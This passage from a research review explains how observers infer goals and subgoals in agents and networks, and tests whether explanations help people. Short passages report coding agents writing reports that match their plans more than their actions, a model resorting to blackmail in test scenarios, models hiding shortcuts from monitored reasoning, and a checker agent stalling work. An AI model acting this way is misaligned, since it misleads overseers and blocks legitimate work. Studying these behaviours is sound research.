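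Other evidence favours goals. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine to changed circumstances, and their choices depended on more than which steps had usually occurred together. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* argues that the network can't account for the goal-directedness of human behaviour, and proposes training networks by reward instead. Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, in *The Goal Circuit Model*, later combined the two approaches by adding goal units to a recurrent network.

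People's adaptability is a serious problem for a network that has learned only six sequences. It is weaker evidence against networks without goal units in general, because a network trained on a much wider range of tasks might adapt as well as people do. The 2004 network does show that a goal tree can describe an agent's behaviour accurately even if the goals in it don't match separate parts inside the agent.

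### Which hierarchy people adopt

Even if people do use a hierarchy, there are many ways to divide a task. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (2014), Alec Solway, Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the best hierarchy is the one that gives the highest probability to the best solutions to all the tasks an agent faces. Equivalently, it is the one that allows the shortest description of those solutions.

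Suppose a route takes six moves, with four possible directions at each. Choosing one of four directions takes 2 bits, so describing the route takes 12. Adding four ready-made routines, such as "go to the bridge", makes each choice one of eight, which takes 3 bits. If one routine covers four of the six moves, the route takes three choices, or 9 bits. If none of the routines is useful, the route still takes six choices, or 18 bits, which is more than it took without them. A good set of subtasks therefore shortens the descriptions of many routes. In a town with two districts joined by a bridge, the bridge is a good subgoal because many trips cross it.

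An experimenter could test whether people follow the principle. Suppose people learn which places on an unseen map are next to each other, and the places form two clusters joined at a bottleneck. If the experimenter then asks where they would put a bus stop to help with future trips, the principle predicts that they will choose the bottleneck.

The principle gives an observer a reason to prefer one tree over another, but it applies to a whole set of tasks, so a single walk to the square provides little evidence. Asking people about a bus stop could also reveal subgoals that watching them travel wouldn't.

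### Estimating intentions from logs

An observer of an opaque agent may have only a log of its states and actions. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate the agent's intentions from such a log. The observer first simplifies the states into a short list of facts, such as "holding soup", then counts how often each action and next state follow each state. These counts give a graph of the agent's habits.

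Next, the observer proposes some desires. A desire d consists of a set of states and an action, a_d, that would fulfil it there, such as handing over the soup when standing at the serving counter. The agent's intention to fulfil d from state s is the probability that it will go on to do so:

I_d(s) = Σ P(p) P(a_d | last state of p), where the sum runs over every path p from s to a state in which the agent could fulfil d.

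Suppose that someone at a street corner goes on to the café with probability 0.7 and otherwise goes home, and that once in the café they order a coffee with probability 0.9. At the corner, their intention to buy coffee is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The observer attributes an intention only if it reaches a chosen threshold, so at the corner they would attribute this one with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 0.7. The observer can also use the graph to explain that the person went into the café because doing so raised the probability of a coffee from 0.63 to 0.9.

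Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. They recorded 1,500 episodes for each graph and proposed three desires: to start filling a pot, to add more onions and to serve. With a threshold of 0.5, the results varied widely:

- In a kitchen divided by a counter, one trained agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time, with a 91% chance of fulfilling it.
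- In a small open kitchen, agents that specialised in serving had one only about 15% of the time.
- Some agents couldn't reach the pots or the serving counter. They never fulfilled any of the three desires, though their job was to pass onions and dishes to their partner.

The last result supports Rajcic and Søgaard, because those agents seem aimless until the observer adds a desire such as "put an onion on the counter". The method helps by showing where a desire may be missing. In one run, an agent went about 80 steps with no attributed intention, and the researchers found that it was waiting for a plate its partner hadn't passed.

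An agent can be very likely to do something without aiming at it. An agent that acted at random also got high intention scores in a few rare states, where almost any series of moves would eventually fulfil a desire. Similarly, if an observer listed casting a shadow among the desires of Anscombe's man at the pump, the man would fulfil that desire every sunny day.

The method also treats each desire separately, although a person would say the cook fills the pot in order to serve soup. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) describes a "ladder" of explanations that would go on to cover what each aim is for, but presents that step as work in progress.

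### What a learned value leaves out

Access to what an agent has learned doesn't always help. Many reinforcement learning agents store only a value for each action in each state. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that these values don't in general reveal which outcome the agent expects.

The proof uses a small example. An agent goes to place 1 or place 2, then goes up or down. At place 1, going up earns 2 and going down earns 1. At place 2, the rewards are reversed. Both first moves therefore have a value of 2, so someone who sees only that value can't tell which place the agent expects to pass through or where it expects to finish. No method that uses only such values can be right in every case.

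Someone with all the agent's values and a map of its environment could simulate its best actions to see what it will do, but its actual future may differ from what it learned to expect. In one of the paper's tests, an agent learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of past games and tended to stop taking cards too early. It had come to expect going bust far more often than a well-trained agent did. Simulating its future games wouldn't have revealed this expectation.

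Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record the expected outcomes during training. Alongside each value Q(s, a), the agent keeps a table H(s, a) of how often it expects to visit every state and take every action afterwards, with later visits counting for less. It updates the two together:

- Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a) ]
- H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, a* is the best action in the next state, and 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the present state and action and 0 everywhere else. If the Q-values and expected visits both start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and summing the results gives exactly Q(s, a). In the small example, both first moves still have the value 2, but one table contains a visit to place 1 and the other a visit to place 2. The researchers found a case of this in a simulated taxi,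 where the tables for the two best actions showed two different, equally good routes.

The guarantee covers agents that store their values in a table. It fails for neural networks, which start from random numbers, although the method still gave plausible results when Yau and colleagues tried it on them. The method also has to run during training, so it can't explain an agent already trained without it. The tables also don't record the purpose of each visit. If the woman always passes a bakery on her way to the café, a table of her expected visits would include both places without showing that she only passes the bakery.

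## Subgoals inside trained networks

An agent has to build a table of expected visits while it learns, and most trained networks have no such table. To find out whether one of them uses subgoals, researchers search its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to action. Suppose a network drives the delivery robot and seems to be heading for junction 2 on its way to the café. Three findings together would show that reaching junction 2 is a subgoal inside the network:

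- *Decoding:* someone who sees only the activations can tell that the robot is heading for junction 2.
- *Control:* if someone changes those activations to the ones that stand for junction 4, the robot goes to junction 4.
- *Persistence:* the activations keep standing for junction 2 until the robot gets there, and then change.

Decoding alone is weak evidence, because the robot's position may reveal the next junction whether or not the network uses that information. Controlling a single turn is also weak evidence, because this may change one action without changing any goal. To show that the goals are nested, researchers would also need to find something in the network that represents the café, and show that the network switches from junction 2 to another junction when the road beyond junction 2 closes. Otherwise, the network may only be looking ahead, working out a series of future moves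 at one level.

The usual tool for decoding is a linear probe, which scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the network's activations and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers train the weights on examples with known answers, then test the probe on new ones. They keep the probe simple to limit how much of the answer it can compute itself. To test control, they use activation interventions, which follow the logic of causal abstraction. They overwrite or add to a running network's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

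### Subgoals learned by predicting actions

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, ran both kinds of test on networks that had learned only to predict. In one simulated setting, an agent moves around a seven-by-seven grid with eight coloured squares and four walls. In the other, a four-legged robot called the ant crosses a smaller grid by applying forces to its eight joints. Each task is a list of colours to visit in order, and stepping on the wrong colour ends the attempt.

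The researchers recorded what skilled agents observed and did in many such tasks. They then trained a network from scratch to predict each agent's next action and, as a secondary aim, its next observation. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the task or the current subgoal. But a network that infers where an agent is heading can predict better, because an agent heading to blue may turn at a corner where one heading to red goes straight.

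Probes could partly decode another agent's subgoal from the network's activations. The grid has four possible subgoals, each a fixed pair of colours. The probes' accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network. Accuracy was limited because an agent's first few steps don't reveal which pair it is heading for, and the probes gave the correct pair a higher probability as the agent's behaviour provided more evidence. These results concern the network's estimate of another agent's goal. Only an intervention could show whether the same activations would guide the network's own actions.

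For the intervention, the researchers froze the network and trained one controller for each subgoal, this time using labels. A controller is a matrix, U, that changes the activations e in one layer at every step:

e ← e + Ue.

They then let the network choose the actions and switched on the controllers in the order that a new task required. The new tasks were longer than the training tasks, with six pairs instead of three in the grid and four colours instead of three for the ant. None of their transitions between subgoals had appeared in a training task. With controllers near the middle layer, the networks completed these tasks at a high rate. A single matrix could hardly contain the skill of walking on four legs, so the network had probably learned how to reach each colour, and the controller only selected which one.

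This is good evidence of control. It isn't evidence of persistence, because the researchers used the labels to decide when to switch.

### Where to read a subgoal and where to change it

The probes worked from the middle of the network through to the last layer, although they got worse near the output in networks that had trained for a long time. The controllers worked best in the middle. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference to the later layers, which turn a subgoal that lasts for many steps into the next action. Near the output, a probe can still read the subgoal, but the network has already mostly chosen the action, so changing the subgoal there comes too late to have much effect on it.

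The layer where a probe works best may therefore be the wrong place to intervene. If an intervention fails at a layer where a probe succeeds, the network may still use the subgoal at an earlier layer.

### Finding subgoals without labels

Kobayashi and colleagues next removed the labels. They added a second network, the metacontroller, which reads the frozen network's activations and produces controllers for it. At each step t it proposes a new code, z̃ₜ, which stands for a controller. A switch, βₜ, takes a value between 0 and 1 and sets how far the new code replaces the old one:

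zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁.

The old controller stays in place if β is 0, and the new one replaces it if β is 1. The metacontroller learns to improve the frozen network's predictions while passing it as little information as possible. During training it has access to the whole recording, including the future, so it can supply the destination that the frozen network would otherwise have to predict. It can do this while passing little information by sending the destination once, at the start of each leg of the trip.

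The metacontroller learned to do roughly this. Its switch stayed close to 0 or 1, although nothing in the training directly required that, and moved to 1 almost exactly when the recorded agent set off for a new subgoal. Each code and its ending therefore work much like an option. The result depended on freezing the first network. When the researchers trained both networks together, the system usually switched once at the beginning and never again, the same kind of collapse that affects learned options.

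The researchers tested whether codes kept their meaning in new situations by taking codes that had been active when the ant reached a particular colour and injecting them into other runs. Injecting a code for blue at step 30 raised the ant's success in reaching blue from 23% to 36%. For a transition that never occurred in training, injecting the right code raised success from 10% to 24%. Most attempts still failed, so "this code means go to blue" is only a rough description, though the noisy method used to collect the codes probably accounts for some of the failures.

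On the new tasks, sampling one action at a time from the trained network succeeded about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from. A policy that chose among the codes reached a high success rate, while every comparison method failed to learn within a million episodes.

These experiments show two levels, subgoals and movements, and the movements are clearly a means to the subgoals. They give no evidence of a third level inside the original network, because the order of the subgoals came from the researchers' labels or from the added policy. The persistence also came from an added part, the metacontroller's switch. The researchers built the tasks from subgoals, so the networks recovered a hierarchy that was already in the data. The networks might not form one from data with a less tidy structure.

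### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what each move does (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). For every square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it.

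When the researchers drew the answers as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

They then designed levels with a short route and a long one. To make the network take the long route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction to the activations at the start of the long route. The table shows how often this worked in each of the network's three layers, compared with adding random weights of similar size.

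| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player walks the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Player pushes a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance. The network also paced in cycles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

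A later study of that network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), located the plan in particular channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. Erasing the stored values of the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Short-term route channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones hold later moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first box has gone, then passes it to a short-term channel.

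This is strong evidence of lookahead at one level. Bush and colleagues also saw the network change which target it planned to use for a box, which hints at a nested subgoal such as "get this box to that target". But their probes decode the directions of pushes, and the target is inferred from where those pushes end. A better test would block the planned route and check whether the network plans another route to the same target.

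### Planned rhymes

Experiments from March 2025 suggest that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyme before it reaches the end of the line, although it writes one word, or part of a word, at a time and could in principle wait. The researchers studied features, which are patterns of activation that they had matched to meanings. In one test, the model had to follow a line ending in "grab it" and wrote one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

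When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also injected features for either "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. The model often changed the rest of the line to fit. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

The features were active only at the line break, and changing them at later words had no effect. A subgoal can therefore persist without a signal that stays active, because a language model of this kind can use activations from earlier words.

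The model chooses other words to reach the planned word, which again is lookahead at one level. When that word was suppressed, the model used "habit", which also rhymes. This hints at nesting, because the model seemed to keep the goal of rhyming after losing one way to achieve it. But both words were active from the start, so suppressing one may simply have left the other.

Other language models plan rhymes less thoroughly. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that altering activations at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model tested, but altering them at the line break changed it in only some. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where a probe can decode the upcoming rhyme from places where replacing the activations changes the line, and counts only the latter as causally active.

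*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a test of whether a planned rhyme shapes the words before it. Researchers steered Qwen-3 models toward a different rhyme, kept the resulting line up to its final word, and then had the unsteered model finish it. The model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The larger models had planned the final word but had done little to fit the earlier words to it.

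### Plans that language-model agents write

Many language-model agents write their subgoals down. *MS-Eval* (2026) describes coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, in which a main agent splits a task into parts and gives each part to a sub-agent with its own instructions, a limited set of tools and a separate working text. The sub-agent returns its results to the main agent. As in feudal reinforcement learning, these goals are nested by design. A sub-agent can also pursue its own part at the expense of the whole. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a checker whose goal is to admit only answers beyond doubt, and which therefore delays the task it is supposed to help with.

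An agent's written plan is easy to read, but it explains the agent's behaviour correctly only if it affects what the agent does. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write a plan and then act one step at a time. The models carried out every step in the planned order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. They followed long plans least often. On one set of web tasks, a Qwen model kept to 62% of its shortest plans and 4% of those with more than ten steps.

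This is a strict test, because one missed step counts as a failure of the whole plan. An agent that carried out each step with probability 0.8, independently of the others, would complete a five-step plan 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time, even though it would carry out most of the steps on average.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. Departing from the plan did not make developers more likely to change the code later, so the agents may often have had good reason to depart from it. But the further they departed from the plan, the more their final reports resembled the plan instead of what they had done. A report that agrees with the plan is therefore poor evidence that the agent followed it.

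An agent that carries out its whole plan might have done the same things without it. *The Default Trap* (2026) proposes checking this by running the same task with two plans that differ in one phrase, and again with no plan. In one example, an agent choosing a hotel has a plan that puts either ratings or prices first. If it looks up ratings first in all three runs, the plan did not affect what it looked up first.

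The plan people give an agent affects how well it performs. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) compared 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight variations of a plan. The standard plan helped the agent fix more problems, but a poor plan was worse than having none. Without a plan, the agent fell back on routines from its training.

It is less clear how long a plan's influence lasts. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) replayed the same run with and without the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan, and measured how much its activations differed. In one Llama model, the difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second, but in a Qwen model it grew over time. Both versions of the run included the agent's later thoughts, which may repeat parts of the plan, so the fall doesn't show that the Llama model abandoned its plan.

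The reasoning an agent writes just before it acts is a better guide to the action itself. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that two models seemed to contradict their stated decisions 26.4% and 22.0% of the time when a program guessed the decision from ordinary prose. When the models marked their decisions with a tag, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers moved reasoning from one decision to another, and the agents acted on the transplanted text. The changes the researchers made to the activations gave them much less control over the agents' actions.

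It is hard to establish which sentences in a model's reasoning affect its actions. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this by replacing sentences in a model's reasoning in scenarios where it might resort to blackmail. Replacements that the researchers wrote or copied from elsewhere had little effect, but some that the model generated eliminated the blackmail entirely. An edit may therefore have no effect only because it doesn't fit the model's own way of reasoning. Training can also make the reasoning less informative, because a model penalised for mentioning shortcuts may learn to take them without mentioning them.

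### Subgoals without names

Some systems are designed to use subgoals that correspond to no human word. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner in which each level predicts future states in its own learned code. A state predicted at one level becomes the subgoal for the level below, and the lowest level plans the robot's movements. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. The subgoals are nested, since each level's plan serves the one above. They need not persist, because the system replans as it goes and may replace a subgoal before the robot reaches it.

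Each subgoal is a list of numbers. Separately trained decoders turn these numbers into pictures to show what they represent. At the higher levels, the pictures preserve the robot's position but not the positions of its legs, so these subgoals can reasonably be read as "be about here, in any pose".

Other subgoals may not translate as well. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026) uses a fixed set of codes whose meanings develop only during training. A person planning routes might aim to visit one profitable area first, but nothing in the training requires any code to match that aim. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. Researchers can still describe such a subgoal by the states that satisfy it and by what the system does when blocked, though an accurate description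 may be too long to use.

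## Explanations given to people, and whether they help

The programmer of a BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent names its goals in advance, whereas a trained network's subgoals may have no names. The intentions are the plans that the agent has adopted. A BDI agent can answer "Why did you do that?" by using its program and a record of its actions. Researchers have less often tested whether the answer helps the person who asked.

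### How an agent answers from its goal tree

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, use the example of Jo, an academic who needs coffee while visiting another university. Jo stands in for the software agent. His goal tree has "get coffee" at the top and three options below it, each with its own steps.

| Option | Possible when | Steps | Coffee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Get a card, go to the kitchen, make coffee | Bad | None |
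| Ann's office | Ann is in | Go to the office, get a pod, make coffee | Good | None |
| Shop | Jo has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee | Very good | High |

Jo also has preferences, which Winikoff and colleagues call valuings. He cares most about the quality of the coffee, then about saving money, then about distance. Suppose Ann is out and Jo pays for a coffee at the shop. If someone asks him why he paid, the program goes through the tree and collects several kinds of reason:

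- *Beliefs:* He had money, which made the shop possible, and Ann was out, which ruled out her office.
- *Valuings:* He preferred the shop to the kitchen, because its coffee is better.
- *Goals:* He wanted to get coffee from the shop.
- *Links:* He had to pay before he could get the coffee.
- *Failures:* If he had gone to Ann's office first and found her gone, the answer would add that he had tried that and failed.

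The program then puts these reasons into English. It omits the top goal, "get coffee", because "get coffee from the shop" already implies it. The agent used this same tree to choose its action, so the answer also describes how it made that choice, which is an advantage over explanations of trained networks.

However, the rules can include a belief that made no difference to the choice. Ann's absence appears in the answer because it ruled out her office. But if quality matters most to Jo and the shop has the best coffee, he would have gone to the shop even if she had been in. By List and Menzies's test, her absence didn't cause his choice. The full system also filters the reasons, which might remove some reasons like this one.

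### Malle's kinds of explanation

The idea of valuings comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle, who studied how people explain behaviour. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, summarise his four kinds of explanation:

- *Causes* explain unintentional behaviour. She woke up because she heard the alarm.
- *Reasons* are what the person had in mind when deciding to act, such as their beliefs and goals.
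- *Causal histories* explain where those reasons came from.
- *Enabling factors* explain how the person was able to do it. He finished the assignment because he worked hard.

Knobe and Malle illustrate the difference between a reason and its causal history with a mother, Jessie, who punishes her son. "He broke the window" gives her reason, because she could have had that thought when she decided to punish him. "She is a tyrant" is not her reason, because she would never have thought "I am a tyrant, so I should punish my son", but her character may explain why the broken window seemed to her a reason to punish him.

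Anscombe's "Why?" is a request for reasons only, and a goal tree mostly provides reasons. "I had money" can also be an enabling factor, since it explains how Jo was able to buy the coffee. But the tree contains no causal histories, so it shows that Jo puts quality above price but not how he came to do so. If a company's purchasing agent kept choosing expensive suppliers, the most useful explanation might be that a programmer had put quality first, but the agent couldn't give that explanation.

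### Choosing the level of an answer

Harbers and colleagues divide "Why did you do that?" into five narrower questions. Suppose someone phones a friend:

- *What was the goal?* To wish him a happy birthday.
- *Why have that goal?* He appreciates birthday calls.
- *How does the action achieve it?* A phone call lets two people talk.
- *Why now?* Today is his birthday.
- *Why this action and not another?* There was no time to visit him.

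A question about an agent's behaviour can have several correct answers at different levels. For example, someone might leave a note on a colleague's desk so that the colleague will find it, and also to remind the colleague of something. The first answer is about where things are, and the second is about what people know.

The designer of an agent partly decides which of these answers it can give. Harbers and colleagues describe a program that plays a job applicant in a training exercise on negotiation. In their first goal tree, the applicant proposes a 40-hour week to explore both sides' wishes about working hours, a subgoal of exploring all their wishes. They found this explanation useless and wrote a second tree, in which the applicant proposes 40 hours because it wants enough time to prepare for a trip around the world.

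The two trees produce exactly the same behaviour. Harbers and colleagues judged the second explanation much more useful at face value, and most people would probably agree. But an explanation can be easier to understand without being true. To check this one, someone could delete the trip from the applicant's goals and see whether the applicant became willing to work longer hours. If it didn't, the trip would not be a real reason for the proposal.

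### One refusal at three levels

Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, propose giving developers, designers and users different accounts of the same events. Their example is a household robot programmed in Jason, a language for BDI agents. The robot brings its owner beer but has to respect a daily limit. When the owner asks for too many, a log of the robot's reasoning can become three narratives:

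- *Implementation level, for developers:* A message arrives and the program creates the goal "owner has beer". It finds one plan whose conditions hold, creates intention 59 to carry it out, assembles the text of an apology and sends it. It then removes the goal.
- *Design level, for software designers:* The robot adopts the goal from its owner but has no plan that can achieve it. It handles the failure with the plan "too much beer" and tells the owner.
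- *Domain level, for users:* The robot receives a request for a beer, finds that the request would break the daily limit, and refuses.

Each explanation stays within one level. At the domain level, the robot refused because of the limit. At the design level, it sent the message because it was handling a failed goal. The levels must also agree, so if one design-level event explains another, the implementation-level events behind the first must help to explain those behind the second. This requirement concerns only what happened in a single run, so it is weaker than causal abstraction, which also covers what would have happened after an intervention.

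Any of these narratives can mislead. The last line of the implementation narrative lists the goal as achieved, presumably because the plan for handling the failure ran to its end, but the owner has no beer. The design-level narrative is correct on this point. The domain-level narrative leaves out a different problem. The robot's apology gives the limit as ten beers a day, but the program refuses only if the owner has already had more than ten, so the robot serves an eleventh beer and refuses the twelfth. The explanation "It refused because of the daily limit" would satisfy the owner, but a health inspector would need to look at the code.

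So far the prototype produces only the implementation and design narratives. Nobody has built the domain level, which is meant for ordinary people, because someone must first list the events that matter to users. In a short summary with the same title, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) suggest extending the framework to agents based on language models. That would be harder, because such an agent's log may contain plans it wrote and then abandoned.

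### The ladder of intentions

In Yan and colleagues' framework, a higher level retells the same events in other words. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a "ladder of intentions" in which each level contains the causes of the level below. The executed action is at the bottom and the designer's intentions are at the top. Montese's example is a self-driving car that is about to change lanes when another car cuts in, and brakes to a halt. Someone could ask about each level in turn:

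- *The action:* Why did the car brake? Braking was what its policy required in that situation.
- *The policy:* Why was it following that policy? It intended to avoid a collision.
- *The priorities:* Why did it act on that intention and not on its intention to change lanes? It could no longer do both, and it put safety first.
- *The design:* Why did it put safety first? Its designers wanted it to.

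One can also ask at every level why the agent believed the lower choice would serve the higher one. The last answer is what Malle calls a causal history, because the designers' wishes are not among the car's own reasons.

Researchers have made less progress on the higher levels. Intention-aware policy graphs can estimate from driving records that the car intended to avoid a collision. Montese is still working on how to explain the car's priorities, and points out that existing methods assume either a single goal or several goals that don't affect each other. The car's two intentions did affect each other, so those methods can't fully explain why it braked.

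### How people describe their own actions

People also choose a level when they describe their own actions. Vallacher, Wegner and Somoza (1989) report that the level depends on how difficult the action seems, including how complex, unfamiliar and long it is. People tend to think of difficult actions in terms of their details, because they want to perform them well. A learner driver may think of what she is doing as releasing the clutch, while an experienced driver may think of it as going to work. If people treat machines similarly, someone new to supervising a robot may want explanations of its movements at first and of its goals later.

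Thinking about the details of an action can also make people easier to persuade. *The Emergence of Action* describes an experiment in which some people drank coffee from unwieldy cups, which made them think about the details of drinking. The researchers then suggested either that drinking coffee was a way to seek stimulation or that it was a way to avoid it. People with unwieldy cups were more likely to accept the suggestion than people with normal cups, and they turned the music they were listening to up or down to match it.

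The experiment was about people's own actions, so it is only suggestive evidence about explanations of machines. But someone who has just struggled through a robot's log may be in a similar position, and may readily accept whichever goal they are offered next.

### Which explanations people prefer

Winikoff and colleagues tested their explanations in two surveys. In the first, 109 people ranked five explanations of where an agent had gone for coffee. They preferred explanations that compared the options, such as that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. They gave lower rankings to one that combined a goal with a belief, such as "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room".

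In the second survey, described in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023), participants imagined that a phone assistant had bought them a bus ticket home, although they usually walked or cycled. They then ranked five explanations.

| Preference | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Most preferred | Valuings and beliefs |
| Middle | Valuings alone; all four elements (valuings, beliefs, goals and links) |
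| Least preferred | Beliefs alone; beliefs and goals |

Including valuings in an explanation made the odds that people would prefer it about 11 times higher. Including beliefs made the odds 2.3 times higher, and including goals made them 1.7 times higher. Including links reduced the odds by 69%, but only the longest explanation contained a link, so people may have disliked its length. Winikoff and Sidorenko advise against limiting an explanation to a single belief or goal.

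Goals and links, which show how one thing serves another, added much less than valuings did. The scenario may explain why. Someone surprised by a bus ticket wants to know why the assistant chose the bus over walking. It helps to learn that no bicycle was available and that the bus is faster, but learning that the assistant wanted them to catch the bus adds almost nothing. Goals might matter more when people can't guess them.

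Both surveys asked people what they liked about explanations of an imaginary system. Nobody had to use an explanation to do anything.

### Guessing what a robot will do

*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) tested both preference and understanding. Its robot takes part in group conversations and has to choose whom to address and what kind of remark to make. A "flat" version makes the whole choice at once. A hierarchical version makes it in stages, for instance choosing first between one person and the whole group, then between starting a topic and responding, and then between a comment and a question. This hierarchy covers decisions about a single remark and contains no long-run goals, so the study is only indirect evidence about explanations in terms of goals and subgoals.

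To explain a choice, the researchers trained simple decision trees to imitate the robot's network. They gave the relevant branches to the language model GPT-5.4, which turned them into a short text. Twenty people then did three tasks with video clips of the robot:

- *Rating explanations:* Average satisfaction was 3.59 for hierarchical explanations and 3.34 for flat ones, which is not a significant difference.
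- *Guessing the robot's choice:* People read an explanation with the choice itself hidden and tried to work out what it was. Neither kind of explanation made them more accurate than having no explanation.
- *Choosing between explanations:* In 80 judgements, people chose the hierarchical explanation 45 times and the flat one 23 times. They accepted both 7 times and neither 5 times. The preference for hierarchical explanations was statistically significant.

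The paper's abstract describes the hierarchical explanations as "rated as more helpful", but only the direct choice showed a reliable difference. The guessing result is disappointing because each explanation was about the choice people had to guess. Nigro and colleagues suggest the task may have been too hard, since several remarks are often reasonable at the same moment. With only 20 participants, the study could also have missed a small benefit.

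### Identifying an agent's goal

The most direct test of whether people can work out an agent's goal is *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), where XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning. The researchers trained four agents to play the video game *Ms. Pacman* with different rewards, so that one learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. A hundred people saw four kinds of explanation and chose which of the four goals each agent had, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each kind of explanation helped them understand the goal.

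| What people saw | Correct goal | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| The rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A picture highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although their accuracy after reading it was close to chance. When they were "very confident" after reading the sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time, compared with 60.3% after watching the video. The highlighted pictures seem to have misled people, because for every goal the most common answer was wrong. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards.

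These figures are rough because each person answered only four questions about each kind of explanation, some found the survey confusing, and the survey didn't check whether people were still paying attention. But the gap between the video and the sentence is large, and the ratings barely reflect it.

None of the four explanations named the agent's goal, and the most successful one just showed people more of the agent's behaviour. This test wouldn't work for answers from a goal tree, because people could copy the goal from the explanation without understanding anything else about the agent.

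### Purposes that the explanation adds

The sample explanations in *HiBRIDGE* show how an explanation can cite goals that the evidence doesn't support. One decision tree reached "address everyone" by testing, among other things, whether an earlier remark had been to the whole group and how much of the talk had been directed at one participant. GPT-5.4's text added that addressing both people made sure attention was shared between them, but nothing in the branches mentions that aim. The text for the flat version similarly claimed that the robot's choice kept the conversation balanced.

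In a separate study, people who talked to the robot rated how equally it balanced participation at 2.83 out of 5 for the hierarchical version and 2.42 for the flat one, both below the midpoint. Readers of the explanations would have learned of a purpose that wasn't in the decision trees and that the robot didn't achieve especially well. The explanations were also two steps away from the network, because they described trees that only imitated the network's choices.

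An explanation like this is easy to believe because people explain each other's behaviour the same way. It gives a reason for the behaviour when the evidence supports only a cause. Adding levels could make this problem worse, since each new purpose makes the explanation more coherent but is also another claim that could be wrong.

### What a better test would measure

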